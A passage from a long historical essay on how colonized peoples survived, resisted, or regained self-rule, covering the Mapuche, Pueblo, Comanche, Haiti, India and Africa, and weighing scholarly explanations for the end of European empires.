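Both states depended mainly on distance. Each fell quickly once a determined official assembled a large enough expedition.

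### How the Mapuche stayed independent

Martín García de Loyola, the officer who captured Túpac Amaru, later became governor of Chile, where he fought the Mapuche, whom the Spaniards called Araucanians. *Explaining outcomes of asymmetric conflicts revisited* (Disi Pavlic, 2017) quotes a Spanish soldier's account of his death. In December 1598 García de Loyola camped at Curalaba with more than forty officers, turned the horses loose and posted no sentries. About 150 Mapuche who had come to rob supply convoys noticed the horses, crept among the tents and killed the governor as he stood holding his chain mail. In the uprising that followed, the Mapuche destroyed more than half of the colony's settlements.

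The Mapuche won this war despite terrible losses from disease. Disi Pavlic cites an estimate that their numbers fell by about 85%, from a million to less than 150,000. Barnett argued against Kokotajlo that a society that loses nine tenths of its people has hardly any power left. The Mapuche lost nearly that share and still drove the Spaniards out of the south, but their losses were spread over decades, and they had no emperor or capital for an epidemic to disable.

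Historians have usually attributed the outcome to that lack of a centre, which had also frustrated de Soto. Disi Pavlic objects that most other peoples without a central ruler fell to Spain. He tests two general theories of wars between unequal sides. One, by Ivan Arreguín-Toft, is that the weaker side does best when the two sides fight in different ways, for example when guerrillas face an army that wants open battle. This fits the war in Chile poorly. The Mapuche lost some of the contests that the theory predicts they would win, and later beat the Spaniards when both sides were using irregular warfare.

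Disi Pavlic prefers an idea from Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, who argue that armies in vehicles learn too little on the ground to tell fighters from civilians. The Spaniards had no vehicles, so he extends the theory to cultural distance, which left them just as ignorant. Cultural distance may help explain why the Spaniards could not end a guerrilla war, but not why they failed in Chile and succeeded in Mexico, where they were equally foreign.

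The Mapuche also overcame one of the Spaniards' main advantages, which was cavalry. The eighteenth-century historian Juan Ignacio Molina, quoted by the campaign site Mapuche Nation, wrote that they saw the value of cavalry in their first battles, soon set about getting good horses, and had them by 1568, seventeen years into the fighting. At first they captured the horses. Horses then multiplied on the grasslands east of the Andes, and according to *Rebel Horsemen of the Americas* (Cambridge University Press, 2009), a neighbouring people, the Pehuenche, traded huge numbers of them back across the mountains. The colonists had no access to those grasslands and ended up with far fewer horses than their enemies. Mapuche fighters also lengthened their pikes to stop cavalry charges and tipped some of them with steel from captured swords.

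Horses changed Mapuche society as well as its army. According to the Museo Chileno de Arte Precolombino's *Kawellu cultura ecuestre mapuche*, the Mapuche measured a chief's standing by how many horses he owned, and when a warrior died they killed his best warhorse for the funeral feast.

### What Spain recognized at Quilín

In 1641 Spain recognized the Mapuche of Chile as an independent people and accepted the Biobío River as its southern frontier. The governor of Chile, the Marquis of Baides, travelled deep into Mapuche territory to make the peace at Quilín, where more than 2,000 Mapuche attended. The Mapuche sacrificed a llama and handed the marquis its heart, and both sides buried weapons. Philip IV ratified the agreement in 1643. The archaeologist Jacob Sauer, who describes the meeting in Americas Quarterly's *When Chile's Indigenous Made the Spanish Back Down*, says the Crown never gave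 any other Indigenous people in the hemisphere this degree of recognition.

Historians disagree about how much Spain conceded to the Mapuche at Quilín in 1641. Some point out that Spanish officials had used the same language about Mapuche independence earlier, and that Philip III had already made the Biobío River the frontier in 1612. Others, following Sergio Villalobos, see the parleys as a stage in the Mapuche's growing dependence on Spanish trade and gifts. The Mapuche also promised to support Spain against foreign enemies, at a time when the king badly wanted his soldiers for a revolt in Catalonia. The view that Spain made a substantial concession is supported by an official Spanish collection of treaties published in 1740, which included Quilín as its only agreement with an Indigenous American people. In practice, Spanish governors did not rule most of the country south of the river,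 and the next major offensives came after Chile became independent.

It is debatable whether the Mapuche kept or regained self-rule. In *They Have NOT “Risen Up and Rebelled”* (2025), Sauer objects to calling the war a rebellion, because the word implies that Spain had effectively ruled the Mapuche beforehand. He is right about the Mapuche as a whole, but the Spaniards had founded towns in the south and made nearby communities work for them, so some families regained self-rule with the victory after 1598.

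Chile confirmed the old frontier in an 1825 treaty with Juan Mariluán, one of the main Mapuche leaders, but later wanted the land beyond it. Between 1861 and 1883 its army advanced south with forts, railways and repeating rifles, while Argentina attacked from the other side of the Andes. Chile left the Mapuche with about half a million hectares in scattered reserves. TheCollector's *The Origins of the Mapuche, Chile’s Largest Indigenous Group* puts their number in Chile today at about 1.8 million, more than the estimate for before the Spaniards came. The Mapuche have no government of their own. In September 2022, Chileans voted 62% to 38% against a draft constitution that would have recognized Indigenous peoples as nations within the state and returned some of their land.

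### The Pueblo Revolt and the Comanche

The Pueblo peoples of New Mexico expelled the Spanish after 82 years under their rule. During years of drought and hunger, Franciscans had raided the Pueblos' ceremonial chambers, and in 1675 the Spanish governor had some of their religious leaders hanged and others whipped. Popé, one of the men who had been whipped, planned an uprising across two dozen towns whose people spoke several unrelated languages. Runners carried knotted cords to each town, and people untied one knot a day until the day of the uprising. In August 1680 the Pueblos killed about 400 of the colonists, including 21 friars, and forced the other 2,000 or so to flee south to El Paso.

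The Pueblo Revolt of 1680 is one of the clearest cases in the Americas of a conquered people regaining self-rule, which lasted twelve years. The Pueblo towns had united against the Spaniards and had less reason to stay united once the Spaniards were gone. Drought and Apache raids continued. In 1692 Diego de Vargas marched from El Paso and persuaded many of the towns to submit. He returned with settlers the next year and took Santa Fe by force. A second revolt failed in 1696.

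The Pueblos still made permanent gains, as the returning Spaniards did not bring back the encomienda and the friars interfered less with Pueblo ceremonies. The Hopi, farther west, never came back under Spanish rule.

A later recovery, by the Maya of eastern Yucatán, lasted longer. In 1847 they rose against the Mexican state and pushed its frontier back to where it had been in the sixteenth century. According to Restall's account in Far Outliers, a series of independent Maya states survived there into the early twentieth century. British traders in neighbouring Belize sold them guns. In both cases the state that lost the territory still had a secure base nearby and eventually used it to return.

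The Comanche, who lived in the mountains and basins north of New Mexico, got their first horses from the Spanish colony through intermediaries. The Pueblo Revolt of 1680 made many more available. In the early eighteenth century the Comanche moved on to the southern plains, where grass was plentiful and a mounted hunter could live off bison. They sold horses and captives and bought guns that French traders had brought up from Louisiana. By the 1780s Spanish governors in Texas and New Mexico were making peace with them and giving them gifts in return. In the 1830s and 1840s Comanche war parties raided hundreds of miles into Mexico.

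The historian Pekka Hämäläinen calls Comanche power an empire, though it had no capital and no officials. Disi Pavlic mentions Francis Goicovich's comparison of the Comanche and the Mapuche, which both built unusually wide military alliances among their own communities.

Horses and guns helped both peoples keep self-rule for a very long time, but not permanently, because they depended on outsiders for guns and could not match the numbers of a growing settler state. In 1874 the U.S. Army burned the Comanche's winter camps and shot more than a thousand of their horses, while commercial hunters were wiping out the bison. The last free Comanche bands surrendered in 1875.

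### Haiti, India and Africa

People whom Europeans had enslaved made Haiti the first independent country in Latin America. In 1789 the French colony of Saint-Domingue had about half a million enslaved people, most of them born in Africa, and fewer than 40,000 whites. The slaves revolted in 1791. As Klose recounts in *Decolonization and Revolution*, they took control of the island under Toussaint Louverture and repelled Spanish, British and French invasions. On 1 January 1804 the victors proclaimed a new state and gave it the island's Indigenous name.

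The name Haiti came from the Taíno, whose society on the island had ended more than two centuries earlier. One subjugated people therefore recovered on land that another had lost for good. The Haitians were not regaining an earlier state of their own, since they came from many African peoples and became a single people under slavery and during the war against it. Independence also did not fully secure their self-rule. France demanded 150 million francs in 1825 in exchange for recognition, and the United States occupied the country from 1915 to 1934.

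India's case is more straightforward because Europeans had never been more than a tiny fraction of the population. In 1947 Britain handed power to governments led by Indians and Pakistanis, with no settler population to take its place. According to Klose, the partition that accompanied independence killed between 200,000 and a million people and displaced more than ten million.

The change came quickly in Africa. Leaving aside white-ruled South Africa, Klose counts only Egypt, Ethiopia and Liberia as formally independent states there in 1945. By 1960 there were 27, and by 1975 the European empires had almost entirely gone.

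Arguably, few African peoples regained the governments they had lost. Britain defeated the Asante Empire in 1900, and in 1957 the Asante became citizens of Ghana, a state whose borders Europeans had drawn. Their king still has great prestige but no army. The Igbo of south-eastern Nigeria tried to secede as Biafra in 1967 and lost a war in which perhaps a million or more people died, mostly of hunger. A Biafran nationalist could fairly say that the Igbo had exchanged one set of outside rulers for another.

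The Igbo of Nigeria and the Asante of Ghana are large groups in countries that no settler minority controls, and members of both have held high office. John Kufuor, an Asante, was president of Ghana for eight years. It therefore seems reasonable to count most African peoples as having regained self-rule jointly with their neighbours, although some small or persecuted groups have good reason to disagree.

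Africa also has cases where settlers took power and later lost it, so settler independence does not always prevent subjugated peoples from regaining self-rule. The white minority in Rhodesia declared independence from Britain in 1965 and governed until 1980, when the country became Zimbabwe. White South Africans ran a fully independent state for decades before Black South Africans could vote in a national election, in 1994.

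### What the Colonial Dates Dataset can and cannot show

The standard source for when European rule began and ended is the Colonial Dates Dataset (COLDAT), which Becker built by merging four earlier datasets. Where they disagree, COLDAT gives both the average date and the latest one. *Introducing COLDAT* (Becker 2019) counts 165 cases in which one of eight colonial powers ruled a territory that now belongs to an independent state. Some countries had two or three colonizers, so the 165 cases involve 128 of the 151 countries outside Europe.

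Becker's latest dates show two big waves of departures.

| European rule ended | Countries | Main places |
|---|---|---|
| By 1830 | 19 | The United States, Haiti, mainland Latin America |
| 1831–1944 | 16 | Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa, Cuba, Egypt, Iraq, some Pacific islands |
| 1945–1975 | 79 | Most of Africa, South and Southeast Asia, the Middle East |
| After 1975 | 14 | Mostly small islands, with Zimbabwe, Djibouti, Belize and Brunei |

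Our World in Data's *A century ago, around half of today's independent countries were European colonies* counts 97 of today's countries as under European rule in 1925, using the same source. The median period of rule for the 128 countries, measured from the first start date to the last end date, was 90 years, which is shorter than the Spanish example suggests. Mexico's was 300 years and Iraq's was 12.

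These durations are rough. Becker's latest-date method starts Yemen's colonial period in 1959, though Britain had held the port of Aden since 1839. It starts India's in 1857, though by then the East India Company had controlled large parts of the country for about a century. The longest period in the data, 513 years, is Cape Verde's, which had no inhabitants before the Portuguese arrived and brought enslaved Africans there.

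The end dates can mislead more seriously, because Becker records when a European power left rather than when local people took over. European rule over the Philippines ended in 1898, but the United States then fought Filipino nationalists for years and stayed until 1946. European rule over Namibia ended in 1920, and South Africa then governed it until 1990. Papua New Guinea's date is also 1920, though Australia ruled it until 1975. All of these countries are independent now, so correcting the dates would only move their recovery later.

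A bigger problem is that the dataset includes only countries that are independent today, as Our World in Data's *Years a country was a European overseas colony* (2023) notes. It also leaves out Denmark's colonies. This selection guarantees that all 128 countries in the dataset have become independent of their colonizers. A people without a state can appear only as part of a state run by others. The Mapuche are counted under Chile, where colonial rule ended in 1818, 65 years before the conquest of the Mapuche was complete. The Comanche are counted under the United States, where colonial rule ended in 1783, when they were near the height of their power.

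*Duration of Colonialism*, a University of Zurich paper, uses a stricter definition, under which colonialism ends when the vast majority of the original population regains full sovereignty. Every country in its sample of African and Asian countries met that standard during the twentieth century. South Africa's date would arguably move from 1920 to 1994. Australia, Canada, Argentina and the United States would have no end date.

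### Where settlers became the state

Klose writes that the first wave ended European capitals' direct control over the American continent but transferred control to the descendants of European settlers. Of the 19 countries in the first row of the table, people of African descent took over Haiti, and governments led mainly by people of European descent took over the other 18. According to a common saying in the Spanish-speaking world, Indians carried out the conquest and Spaniards carried out the independence.

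Many Indigenous people fought in the wars of independence, on both sides. Some had good reason to prefer the king, because the Crown had recognized their communities' land and officers in return for tribute, and creole liberals wanted to replace these with private property and equal citizenship. In southern Colombia and the highlands around Huanta in Peru, Indigenous royalists kept fighting after Spain's defeat. So did some of the Mapuche, who according to Restall defended the monarchy they had once defied. In 1824 and 1825 Bolívar ordered the division of communal land in Peru and abolished the hereditary authority of Indigenous lords. Independence took away some of the limited self-government Restall meant when he called the conquest incomplete.

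None of the states that Spain conquered in the Americas before 1600 was ever restored. The closest attempt came in 1816, when General Manuel Belgrano proposed a constitutional monarchy under a descendant of the Incas at the congress that declared Argentina's independence. Several delegates liked the idea, partly because it might win support in Peru, but it was never carried out. Tlaxcala, Cortés's most important ally, is now the smallest of Mexico's 31 states. It has an elected governor, but neither the office nor the vote is reserved for descendants of the old Tlaxcalans.

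Having an Indigenous head of state does not necessarily mean that a country's Indigenous peoples have regained self-rule. Benito Juárez, a Zapotec who grew up speaking no Spanish, was president of Mexico for most of the period between 1858 and 1872. His liberal movement broke up Indigenous villages' communal land, and much of it passed to large estates.

According to Klose, Britain granted its settlers in Canada, Australia and New Zealand increasing self-government from 1839 onwards, hoping to keep them in the empire, until a 1931 law opened the way to full sovereignty. He adds that this process completely marginalized the original inhabitants. By 1931, Australia ruled New Guinea as a colonial power, and New Zealand ruled Samoa. In the United States, most of the conquest west of the Appalachians took place after independence.

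International law later made the same distinction. When the United Nations set up its rules for colonies, Belgium argued that they should also cover Indigenous peoples inside independent states. Belgium, which ruled the Congo, was trying to embarrass its critics, but its argument was fair. Latin American governments were among those that resisted it. In 1960 the General Assembly settled on a test based on whether a territory is geographically separate from the country that runs it, which in practice usually means across an ocean. This excluded Indigenous nations within the Americas and Australia. In 2007 the Assembly adopted a declaration on the rights of Indigenous peoples, which gives them a right to self-determination but rules out breaking up existing states. Only Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, and all four have since endorsed it.

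### Partial recoveries today

Bolivia has gone furthest in changing a state that creoles founded. In 2005 its voters elected Evo Morales, an Aymara coca farmer, as president. The 2009 constitution defined the country as a "plurinational" state. The constitution also made 36 Indigenous languages official alongside Spanish, reserved some seats in parliament for smaller peoples, gave Indigenous courts equal rank with ordinary ones, and let communities set up autonomous governments. The Guaraní municipality of Charagua formed the first of these governments in 2017, but only a handful of others have followed.

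Even Morales did not always respect this autonomy. In 2011 his government tried to build a road through the territory of several lowland peoples, and police broke up their protest march with tear gas. He left office in 2019 under pressure from protesters and the army after a disputed election. His party returned to power the next year but then split, and its official candidate won only about 3% of the vote in the 2025 election. Rodrigo Paz, a centrist senator and the son of a former president, took office that November. Paz did very well in the Aymara and Quechua highlands, so his victory was not simply a return to rule by outsiders. The highland peoples can now help choose and remove the national government, which they could not do before 1952 because Bolivia required voters to be literate.

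Canada created the territory of Nunavut in 1999 after a land agreement with the Inuit, who make up about 85% of its population. Its government represents all residents, but Inuit voters decide who runs it. The territory covers a fifth of Canada and has about 40,000 people, and most of its budget comes from the federal government. In January 2024 Canada agreed to hand over control of public land and minerals to the territory by April 2027.

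Greenland's Inuit have the strongest position of any Indigenous people still inside another country's borders. Danish colonization began in 1721. In 1953 Denmark made the island part of the kingdom without a referendum there. It granted home rule in 1979 and wider self-government in 2009. Nearly 90% of Greenland's 57,000 people are Inuit. The island's parliament controls most domestic matters, while Denmark keeps defence and most foreign policy and pays roughly half of the public budget. Danish law recognizes the Greenlanders as a people with a right to become independent, subject to a referendum and the consent of the Danish parliament. When President Donald Trump renewed his demand for American control of the island in 2025, the leaders of all the parties in Greenland's parliament jointly rejected it.

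In the United States, tribal governments run courts, police forces, schools and businesses, and the federal government recognizes more than 570 tribes. The Supreme Court gave them an unexpected victory in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020). Congress had promised the Muscogee (Creek) Nation a reservation in what is now eastern Oklahoma after driving them out of the Southeast in the 1830s. The Court held, by five votes to four, that Congress had never abolished that reservation, so the state could not prosecute Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole man, for serious crimes committed there. Lower courts soon applied the same reasoning to the Cherokee, Chickasaw, Choctaw and Seminole reservations. The five reservations together cover over 40% of Oklahoma. The courts did not apply it to the Comanche reservation, which they consider abolished.

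The ruling gives the tribes less authority than the map suggests. Most people on these lands are not tribal citizens, and tribes generally cannot prosecute them. In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), the Court let the state prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians on reservations. Congress could also abolish the Muscogee reservation by passing a law. The tribes govern themselves, but within limits that a much larger population can change without their consent. Nunavut is similarly vulnerable because it exists partly by federal statute.

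Australia has less to show. In 2023 about 60% of voters rejected a proposal for an Indigenous body that could merely have advised parliament.

### Outcomes people by people

The table sets eleven peoples against the four measures of recovery.

| People | Survival as a people | Population | Self-rule | Cultural continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nahua (Mexico) | Yes | Largely recovered, extent disputed | None beyond local government | Language widely spoken, state religion gone |
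| Quechua speakers (Peru) | Yes | Largely recovered, extent disputed | None beyond local government | Language strong, most khipu unread |
| Mapuche (Chile) | Yes | Above an estimate for the 1530s | Kept by most until the nineteenth century, none now | Language in decline, many ceremonies continue |
| Pueblo peoples (United States) | Yes | Partly or fully recovered | Regained 1680–92, tribal governments now | Strong in language and religion |
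| Comanche (United States) | Yes | Below its eighteenth-century peak | Kept until 1875, tribal government now | Very few fluent speakers |
| Taíno (Caribbean) | Disputed | Many descendants, nearly all of mixed ancestry | None | Mostly lost |
| Aboriginal Australians | Yes | Nearly a million, within the range of estimates for 1788 | None beyond local bodies | Many languages lost, some strong |
| Greenland Inuit | Yes | Far larger | Extensive since 1979, short of independence | Strong, and Greenlandic is the official language |
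| Haitians | A new people, formed under slavery | Far larger | Won in 1804, interrupted 1915–34 | African traditions in religion and music, new language |
| Asante (Ghana) | Yes | Far larger | Shared in an independent state since 1957 | Strong |
| Indians | Yes | Far larger | Regained in 1947 | Strong |

Ten of the eleven peoples still exist as peoples beyond serious dispute, but only the Haitians, the Asante and the Indians live in independent states that they or their neighbours control. All three regained self-rule in places where Europeans were a small minority. The Comanche and the Mapuche lost self-rule to republics that had themselves thrown off colonial rule.

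The record looks much better when counted by individuals instead of peoples. The United Nations estimates that 750 million people, almost a third of humanity, lived in dependent territories in 1945, most of them in Asia and Africa. Fewer than two million live in the 17 territories still on its list of non-self-governing territories. The great majority of people under colonial rule in 1945 lived in countries that regained self-rule within thirty years. But no descendants of the people living in the Americas in 1600 have ever lived in a restored Indigenous state.

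Premise 3 is therefore true of the colonial powers, nearly all of which have given up formal rule over their colonies, but it is often false of the peoples they conquered. The Nahua of central Mexico, for example, still have no state of their own, although Spanish rule there ended in 1821.

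## Why colonial rule ended where it did

Creoles took over the government when Spain left Mexico in 1821, and Indians and Pakistanis did when Britain left India in 1947. Premise 4 is that colonial rule ended because of conditions that historians can identify. A good account of those conditions should explain both why the empires left and who governed after them.

Historians do not agree even about why the empires left. Darwin (2025), in *The Late Colonial State Revisited*, writes that scholars are no closer to an agreed explanation than they were fifty years ago. Some put nationalist resistance first, some politics in the metropole, and some shifts of power between states. Darwin finds it most plausible that each of these set off the others. Six more specific conditions come up repeatedly:

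1. The rulers needed the people they ruled.
2. The ruled stayed, or became, a majority.
3. Weapons, skills and political ideas spread to the ruled.
4. The rulers had rivals.
5. Some of the rulers objected to what their own side was doing.
6. Rule came to cost more than it returned, and each generation of rulers had to choose it again.

### Rulers who needed the ruled

People who live off the work of others have a reason to keep them alive, and they lose something when the workers leave or refuse to work. In 1618 the veteran conquistador Bernardo de Vargas Machuca used this point to deny that the Spanish had set out to destroy the Indigenous population. Restall's *Apocalypse Then?* quotes his argument that doing so "would end everything without gathering souls for heaven nor vassals for the King". His argument was self-serving, since the encomienda and the mita had killed many of the workers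 Spain depended on, but Spain did have the interest he described.

Andean men escaped the mita, the labour draft for Potosí, by moving from the provinces that owed it to places where it did not apply, and by 1692 the viceroy had cut the draft by more than two thirds, to about 4,000 men a year. The workers had improved the terms of their subjugation, but Spain went on ruling Peru for another 130 years.

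Britain depended on India for soldiers and taxes. Darwin notes that the Government of India had its own army, almost as big as Britain's, and made it available for imperial purposes. About 2.5 million Indians served in the Second World War, and by the end of the war Britain owed India about £1.3 billion. In February 1946 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied in Bombay and other ports. The mutiny lasted less than a week, but officials now doubted that Indian forces would put down a mass revolt. Such doubts were unusual. Lee and Paine write in *What Were the Political Effects of Decolonization?* (2017) that colonial armies under European generals stayed overwhelmingly loyal to the colonial power, despite occasional risings.

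In Africa, the rulers needed intermediaries above all. In "The Thin White Line" (1980), Anthony Kirk-Greene, a historian and former colonial officer in Nigeria, counted about 1,200 administrators governing some 43 million people in British tropical Africa in the late 1930s, or one for every 36,000. Darwin explains that there were so few because the colonies raised little tax and European officials were expensive. Governors therefore made bargains with local "big men", which they later dignified as "indirect rule". Chiefs collected taxes and found labourers, and in return the government backed their authority.

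A government so thinly staffed could not have survived if all its chiefs, clerks and policemen had refused to work for it. They seldom had reason to refuse together, because many owed their salaries and power to the colonial state.

Needing a people's labor also gave rulers a reason to stay, which is the main doubt about this condition. Spain held on to Peru more tightly because it depended on Andean silver miners. This dependence also protects a people only while they are hard to replace. On Hispaniola, colonists who ran short of Taíno workers bought enslaved Africans.

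### A majority that stayed

A small foreign minority can govern a country but can hardly keep it permanently. In India in 1931, about one in every 2,000 people was European, far too few to take over the state when British rule ended.

A group's size mattered more once people accepted that governments should be elected, because a majority could then take over a state by voting, without defeating its army. White Rhodesians, about 5% of the population in the 1970s, and white South Africans both resisted equal voting for this reason. Both lost power at the first elections in which everyone could vote.

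But a majority without the vote can stay subjugated for a very long time. Fernando Navarro y Noriega estimated that New Spain's population in 1810 was about 60% Indigenous and about 18% of European descent, yet the creoles took over from Spain.

### Weapons, skills and ideas

On 1 March 1896, an Italian army of about 17,000, many of them Eritreans, attacked the forces of Emperor Menelik II at Adwa, in northern Ethiopia. Italy claimed Ethiopia as a protectorate based on a treaty whose Italian and Amharic texts differed. Menelik had perhaps 100,000 men, tens of thousands of modern rifles and some artillery. He had bought weapons from French and other dealers, and Italy had supplied some while trying to win him over. The Ethiopians killed about 6,000 of the attackers, and that October Italy recognized Ethiopia's independence.

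Adwa is the best-known African victory over a European invasion, and it shows that a large state could defeat a European army once the gap in weapons had narrowed. It is limited as evidence about recovery because Ethiopia was defending an independence it had never lost, and because the gap opened again. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and mustard gas, and held the capital by May 1936. British imperial troops and Ethiopian fighters drove the Italians out in 1941, during a war between European powers.

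Political ideas spread more widely among colonized peoples than artillery did. Gandhi, Nehru and Jinnah all trained as lawyers in London, and Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence, studied in Pennsylvania. Klose notes that Ho Chi Minh deliberately placed Vietnam's declaration of independence in the tradition of the American and French revolutions. Educated nationalists were selective about what they took from Europe. *Popular Sovereignty and the End of Empire* opens in 1935 with the economist Joseph Kumarappa at the University of Allahabad, comparing liberal democracy with Soviet communism as models for colonized peoples.

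Such leaders could argue with officials on the officials' own terms, run parties and newspapers, and staff a government once colonial rule ended. It is harder to show that they caused the colonial power to leave. Elected offices could also divide a nationalist movement. After Britain let elected Indian ministers run much of provincial government in 1919, many politicians used the system to benefit their own region, religion or class. When Britain gave ministers full control of the provinces in 1937, many leading figures in the Indian National Congress thought the change more likely to derail independence than to bring it closer, according to Darwin.

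Improvements in how well insurgents fought do not explain much either. Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson found that governments facing insurgents won about four in five wars before the First World War and only about two in five afterwards. In *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, MacDonald (2013) challenges both of the usual explanations for this decline, that armies adopted the wrong structure and doctrine and that insurgents became deadlier and more motivated. He looks for its origins in colonial rule itself. The history of conquest gives this approach some support. Cortés and Pizarro could recruit whole peoples who wanted help against a neighbour, whereas a French commander in Algeria in the 1950s was competing for recruits with a movement that promised to remove the French.

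### Rivals

Napoleon's invasion of Spain is the clearest case of a rival ending an empire. Klose describes how, after an earlier war, Britain and Spain tightened political and fiscal control over their American colonies from the 1760s to repair their finances. Creoles resented this but mostly wanted fairer treatment within the empire. In 1808 the French occupied Spain and imprisoned its king, and committees called juntas took power in the colonies, at first in the king's name. When the king returned in 1814 as a reactionary, the conflict between republicans and royalists grew into a series of wars for independence. The same French offensive had a milder result in Brazil. The Portuguese court fled there in 1807, and in 1822 the crown prince, who had stayed in Brazil, declared the colony independent and made himself emperor.

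The two world wars did similar damage on a larger scale. Japan overran the British, Dutch and American colonies in Southeast Asia in a matter of months in 1941–42. Indonesian nationalists declared independence two days after Japan surrendered in August 1945, before the Dutch could return. The United States then pressed the Dutch to leave by threatening to withhold postwar aid. The Soviet Union armed anticolonial movements and backed them at the United Nations.

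The best statistical evidence for outside causes comes from the sociologist David Strang's *Global Patterns of Decolonization, 1500-1987* (1991). Strang used event history analysis to estimate the chance that colonial rule ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. He found that this chance varied greatly from one historical period to another but hardly at all with the age of the colony. Jamaica became independent in 1962 after three centuries of British rule, and Tanganyika in 1961 after about four decades.

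By a rough estimate from Becker's dates, the number of today's countries under European rule fell by about 0.2% a year between 1925 and 1945, and by about 6% a year over the next three decades.

Strang infers that the main causes lay outside the colonies. The presence of one dominant world power, the rise of anticolonial political argument, and the spread of independence from one colony to others help explain the shifts. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. If nationalist parties grew in many colonies at once, the timing of independence would also depend on the calendar year rather than each colony's age, even though the cause was internal. In *Decolonization* (2017), Jansen and Osterhammel trace a new scale of anticolonial unrest back to the years after the First World War, so something like this did happen.

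Rivals can also take the colonies for themselves. Britain made up for losing its American colonies by expanding in India, and its empire was larger after the First World War than before. Even formal independence might mean little if no rival opposed the colonial power. Britain declared Egypt independent in 1922 but kept a garrison in Cairo and control of foreign policy. Darwin recounts that in 1935 the British High Commissioner warned the king that appointing an unfriendly government would cut his reign short, and the king answered, "J'accepte". Darwin thinks African independence might have looked much like Egypt's in a different international climate.

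*Rethinking the End of Empire* emphasizes dealings between great powers and self-interested local elites. This fits the difference between 1922 and 1960. Egypt's king had no power other than Britain to turn to in 1922, but by 1960 African leaders who disliked Britain's terms could seek support from Washington or Moscow.

### Rulers who objected

The friar Las Casas had come to the Caribbean as a colonist and held an encomienda until he gave it up in 1514. Restall says that the court took his condemnations of Spanish cruelty seriously and that they eventually influenced policy.

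Their greatest effect was the New Laws of 1542. These laws banned the enslavement of Indigenous people, forbade new encomiendas, and returned existing ones to the Crown when the holder died, so colonists could no longer leave them to their children. In Mexico officials suspended the laws to avoid a revolt. In Peru the viceroy tried to enforce them, and Gonzalo Pizarro, a half-brother of the conqueror, led a colonist rebellion that killed the viceroy in 1546. By then the king had already given way on inheritance. His envoy Pedro de la Gasca won over most of the rebels with pardons and had Pizarro executed in 1548.

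The episode shows that an objector at court could change the law, and that colonists an ocean away could make the king change it back. Objections succeeded where they coincided with royal interest. The Crown had its own reason to listen to Las Casas, since hereditary lords in Peru would have been hard to control. In the 1560s he went much further and argued that Spain should restore the Inca ruler at Vilcabamba. Spain instead executed the last Inca ruler there in 1572.

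Later objectors had a stronger argument because the colonizing countries had changed how they justified their own governments. In 1600 a Castilian peasant and a Nahua farmer were both subjects of a king neither had chosen. Once the French and the British held that authority came from the people, they had to explain why this did not apply in the colonies. Strang's *The Inner Incompatibility of Empire and Nation* (1992) argues that this tension helped end the British, French and American empires. Rulers who believed in popular sovereignty found it hard to dismiss colonial demands for autonomy, and they set up colonial legislatures where people could make those demands.

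Strang extended the argument in *British and French political institutions and the patterning of decolonization* (1994), an event history analysis of the two largest empires. He distinguishes three kinds of citizenship: equal legal status, the vote, and social benefits. Unequal legal status caused relatively little trouble, partly because colonial courts often left disputes between Africans or Asians to local law. The gap between Europeans and colonial subjects in voting and benefits grew as Europeans gained more of both. Governments were unwilling to make colonial subjects full members of the nation and found it "unappetizing" to crush movements built on Western models.

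In 1946 France made its colonial subjects citizens, though without equal votes. African railway workers in French West Africa then struck for more than five months in 1947–48 for the same terms as French staff, and unions later won family allowances. The historian Frederick Cooper argues that the cost of equality was one reason France handed budgets to elected African governments from 1956, since African taxpayers would then have to pay for workers' claims. All of French West Africa was independent by the end of 1960.

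However, self-government for settlers could make matters worse for everyone else. The sociologist Michael Mann argues that settler democracies were often more murderous towards Indigenous people than distant royal officials. The citizens of the United States believed in popular sovereignty throughout the conquest of the West, but they did not regard the Comanche as part of the sovereign people.

### Costs, returns and new generations

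In January 1957 Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, asked his officials for something like a profit and loss account for each colony. They reported that the economic arguments for and against independence were fairly evenly matched, which counts against the view that Britain left because the empire had stopped being profitable. Malaya and the Gold Coast became independent that year, and their rubber, tin and cocoa had been among the empire's best sources of dollars.

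In 2011, the political scientist Erik Gartzke and the economist Dominic Rohner proposed a long-run explanation in which a jump in technology lets a state expand, but its advantage shrinks as wages rise at home and military technology spreads. Economic development also makes conquest less rewarding. A sugar island or a silver mine is worth seizing when land and minerals are the main sources of wealth, but a rich industrial economy gains more by trading than by occupying territory. The theory explains why the great powers stopped founding colonies as well as why they gave up old ones. It is less useful for explaining why a particular colony became independent in 1957 rather than 1937.

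Costs rose partly because of the rulers' own decisions. After 1945 Britain and France put more money and people into their colonies than ever before. Darwin describes agricultural experts going into African villages to increase production, sometimes with rules that farmers distrusted, while governments held down the prices they paid for crops. This gave rural people who had seldom dealt with the state a grievance against it. A colonial government could keep its spending low by doing little, but trying to develop the country could provoke more opposition.

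Colonial rule also depended on a steady supply of new officials, and a young Briton in 1960 did not have to share the assumptions of 1935. In Darwin's sketch of the typical African colony before 1939, officials considered self-government so remote that it had no effect on politics. Many of their successors ended their careers by arranging self-government.

The same thing happened abruptly in Portugal. Its dictatorship fought in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau for more than a decade, conscripting young men for long terms. António Salazar, the dictator who began the wars, died in 1970 without changing his mind about them. In April 1974 junior officers who saw no prospect of winning overthrew the government, and by the end of 1975 all three colonies were independent.

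### Where the statistical studies disagree

*Letting go without a fight* (Goldsmith and He, 2008) examined conflicts between empires and colonies moving toward independence from 1900 to 1994. Democratic empires were significantly less likely to go to war with departing colonies, but whether the colony was democratic made no significant difference. War was more likely when the two sides were nearly equal in power, and less likely when the empire was in decline.

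Goldsmith and He agree with Strang that institutions in the metropole mattered, but not about how. Strang stresses a conflict of principles, while Szostak, in *Unprecedented Development*, stresses public debate, through which voters in Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands could question the empire and change policy. Goldsmith and He found that institutions made colonial war less likely mainly by limiting what leaders could do without the consent of others, such as parliament, and not through mass politics or electoral competition.

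None of the three accounts easily explains the exceptions. The Netherlands fought Indonesian nationalists from 1945 to 1949, and France fought in Indochina and then Algeria. Popular government did not reliably make these wars gentler. France, for example, moved about two million Algerian villagers into camps. In *Civilized Barbarism*, MacDonald assembled data on 193 colonial wars between 1816 and 2003, and argues that colonial powers had distinctive incentives to harm civilians, some of them rooted in norms and institutions.

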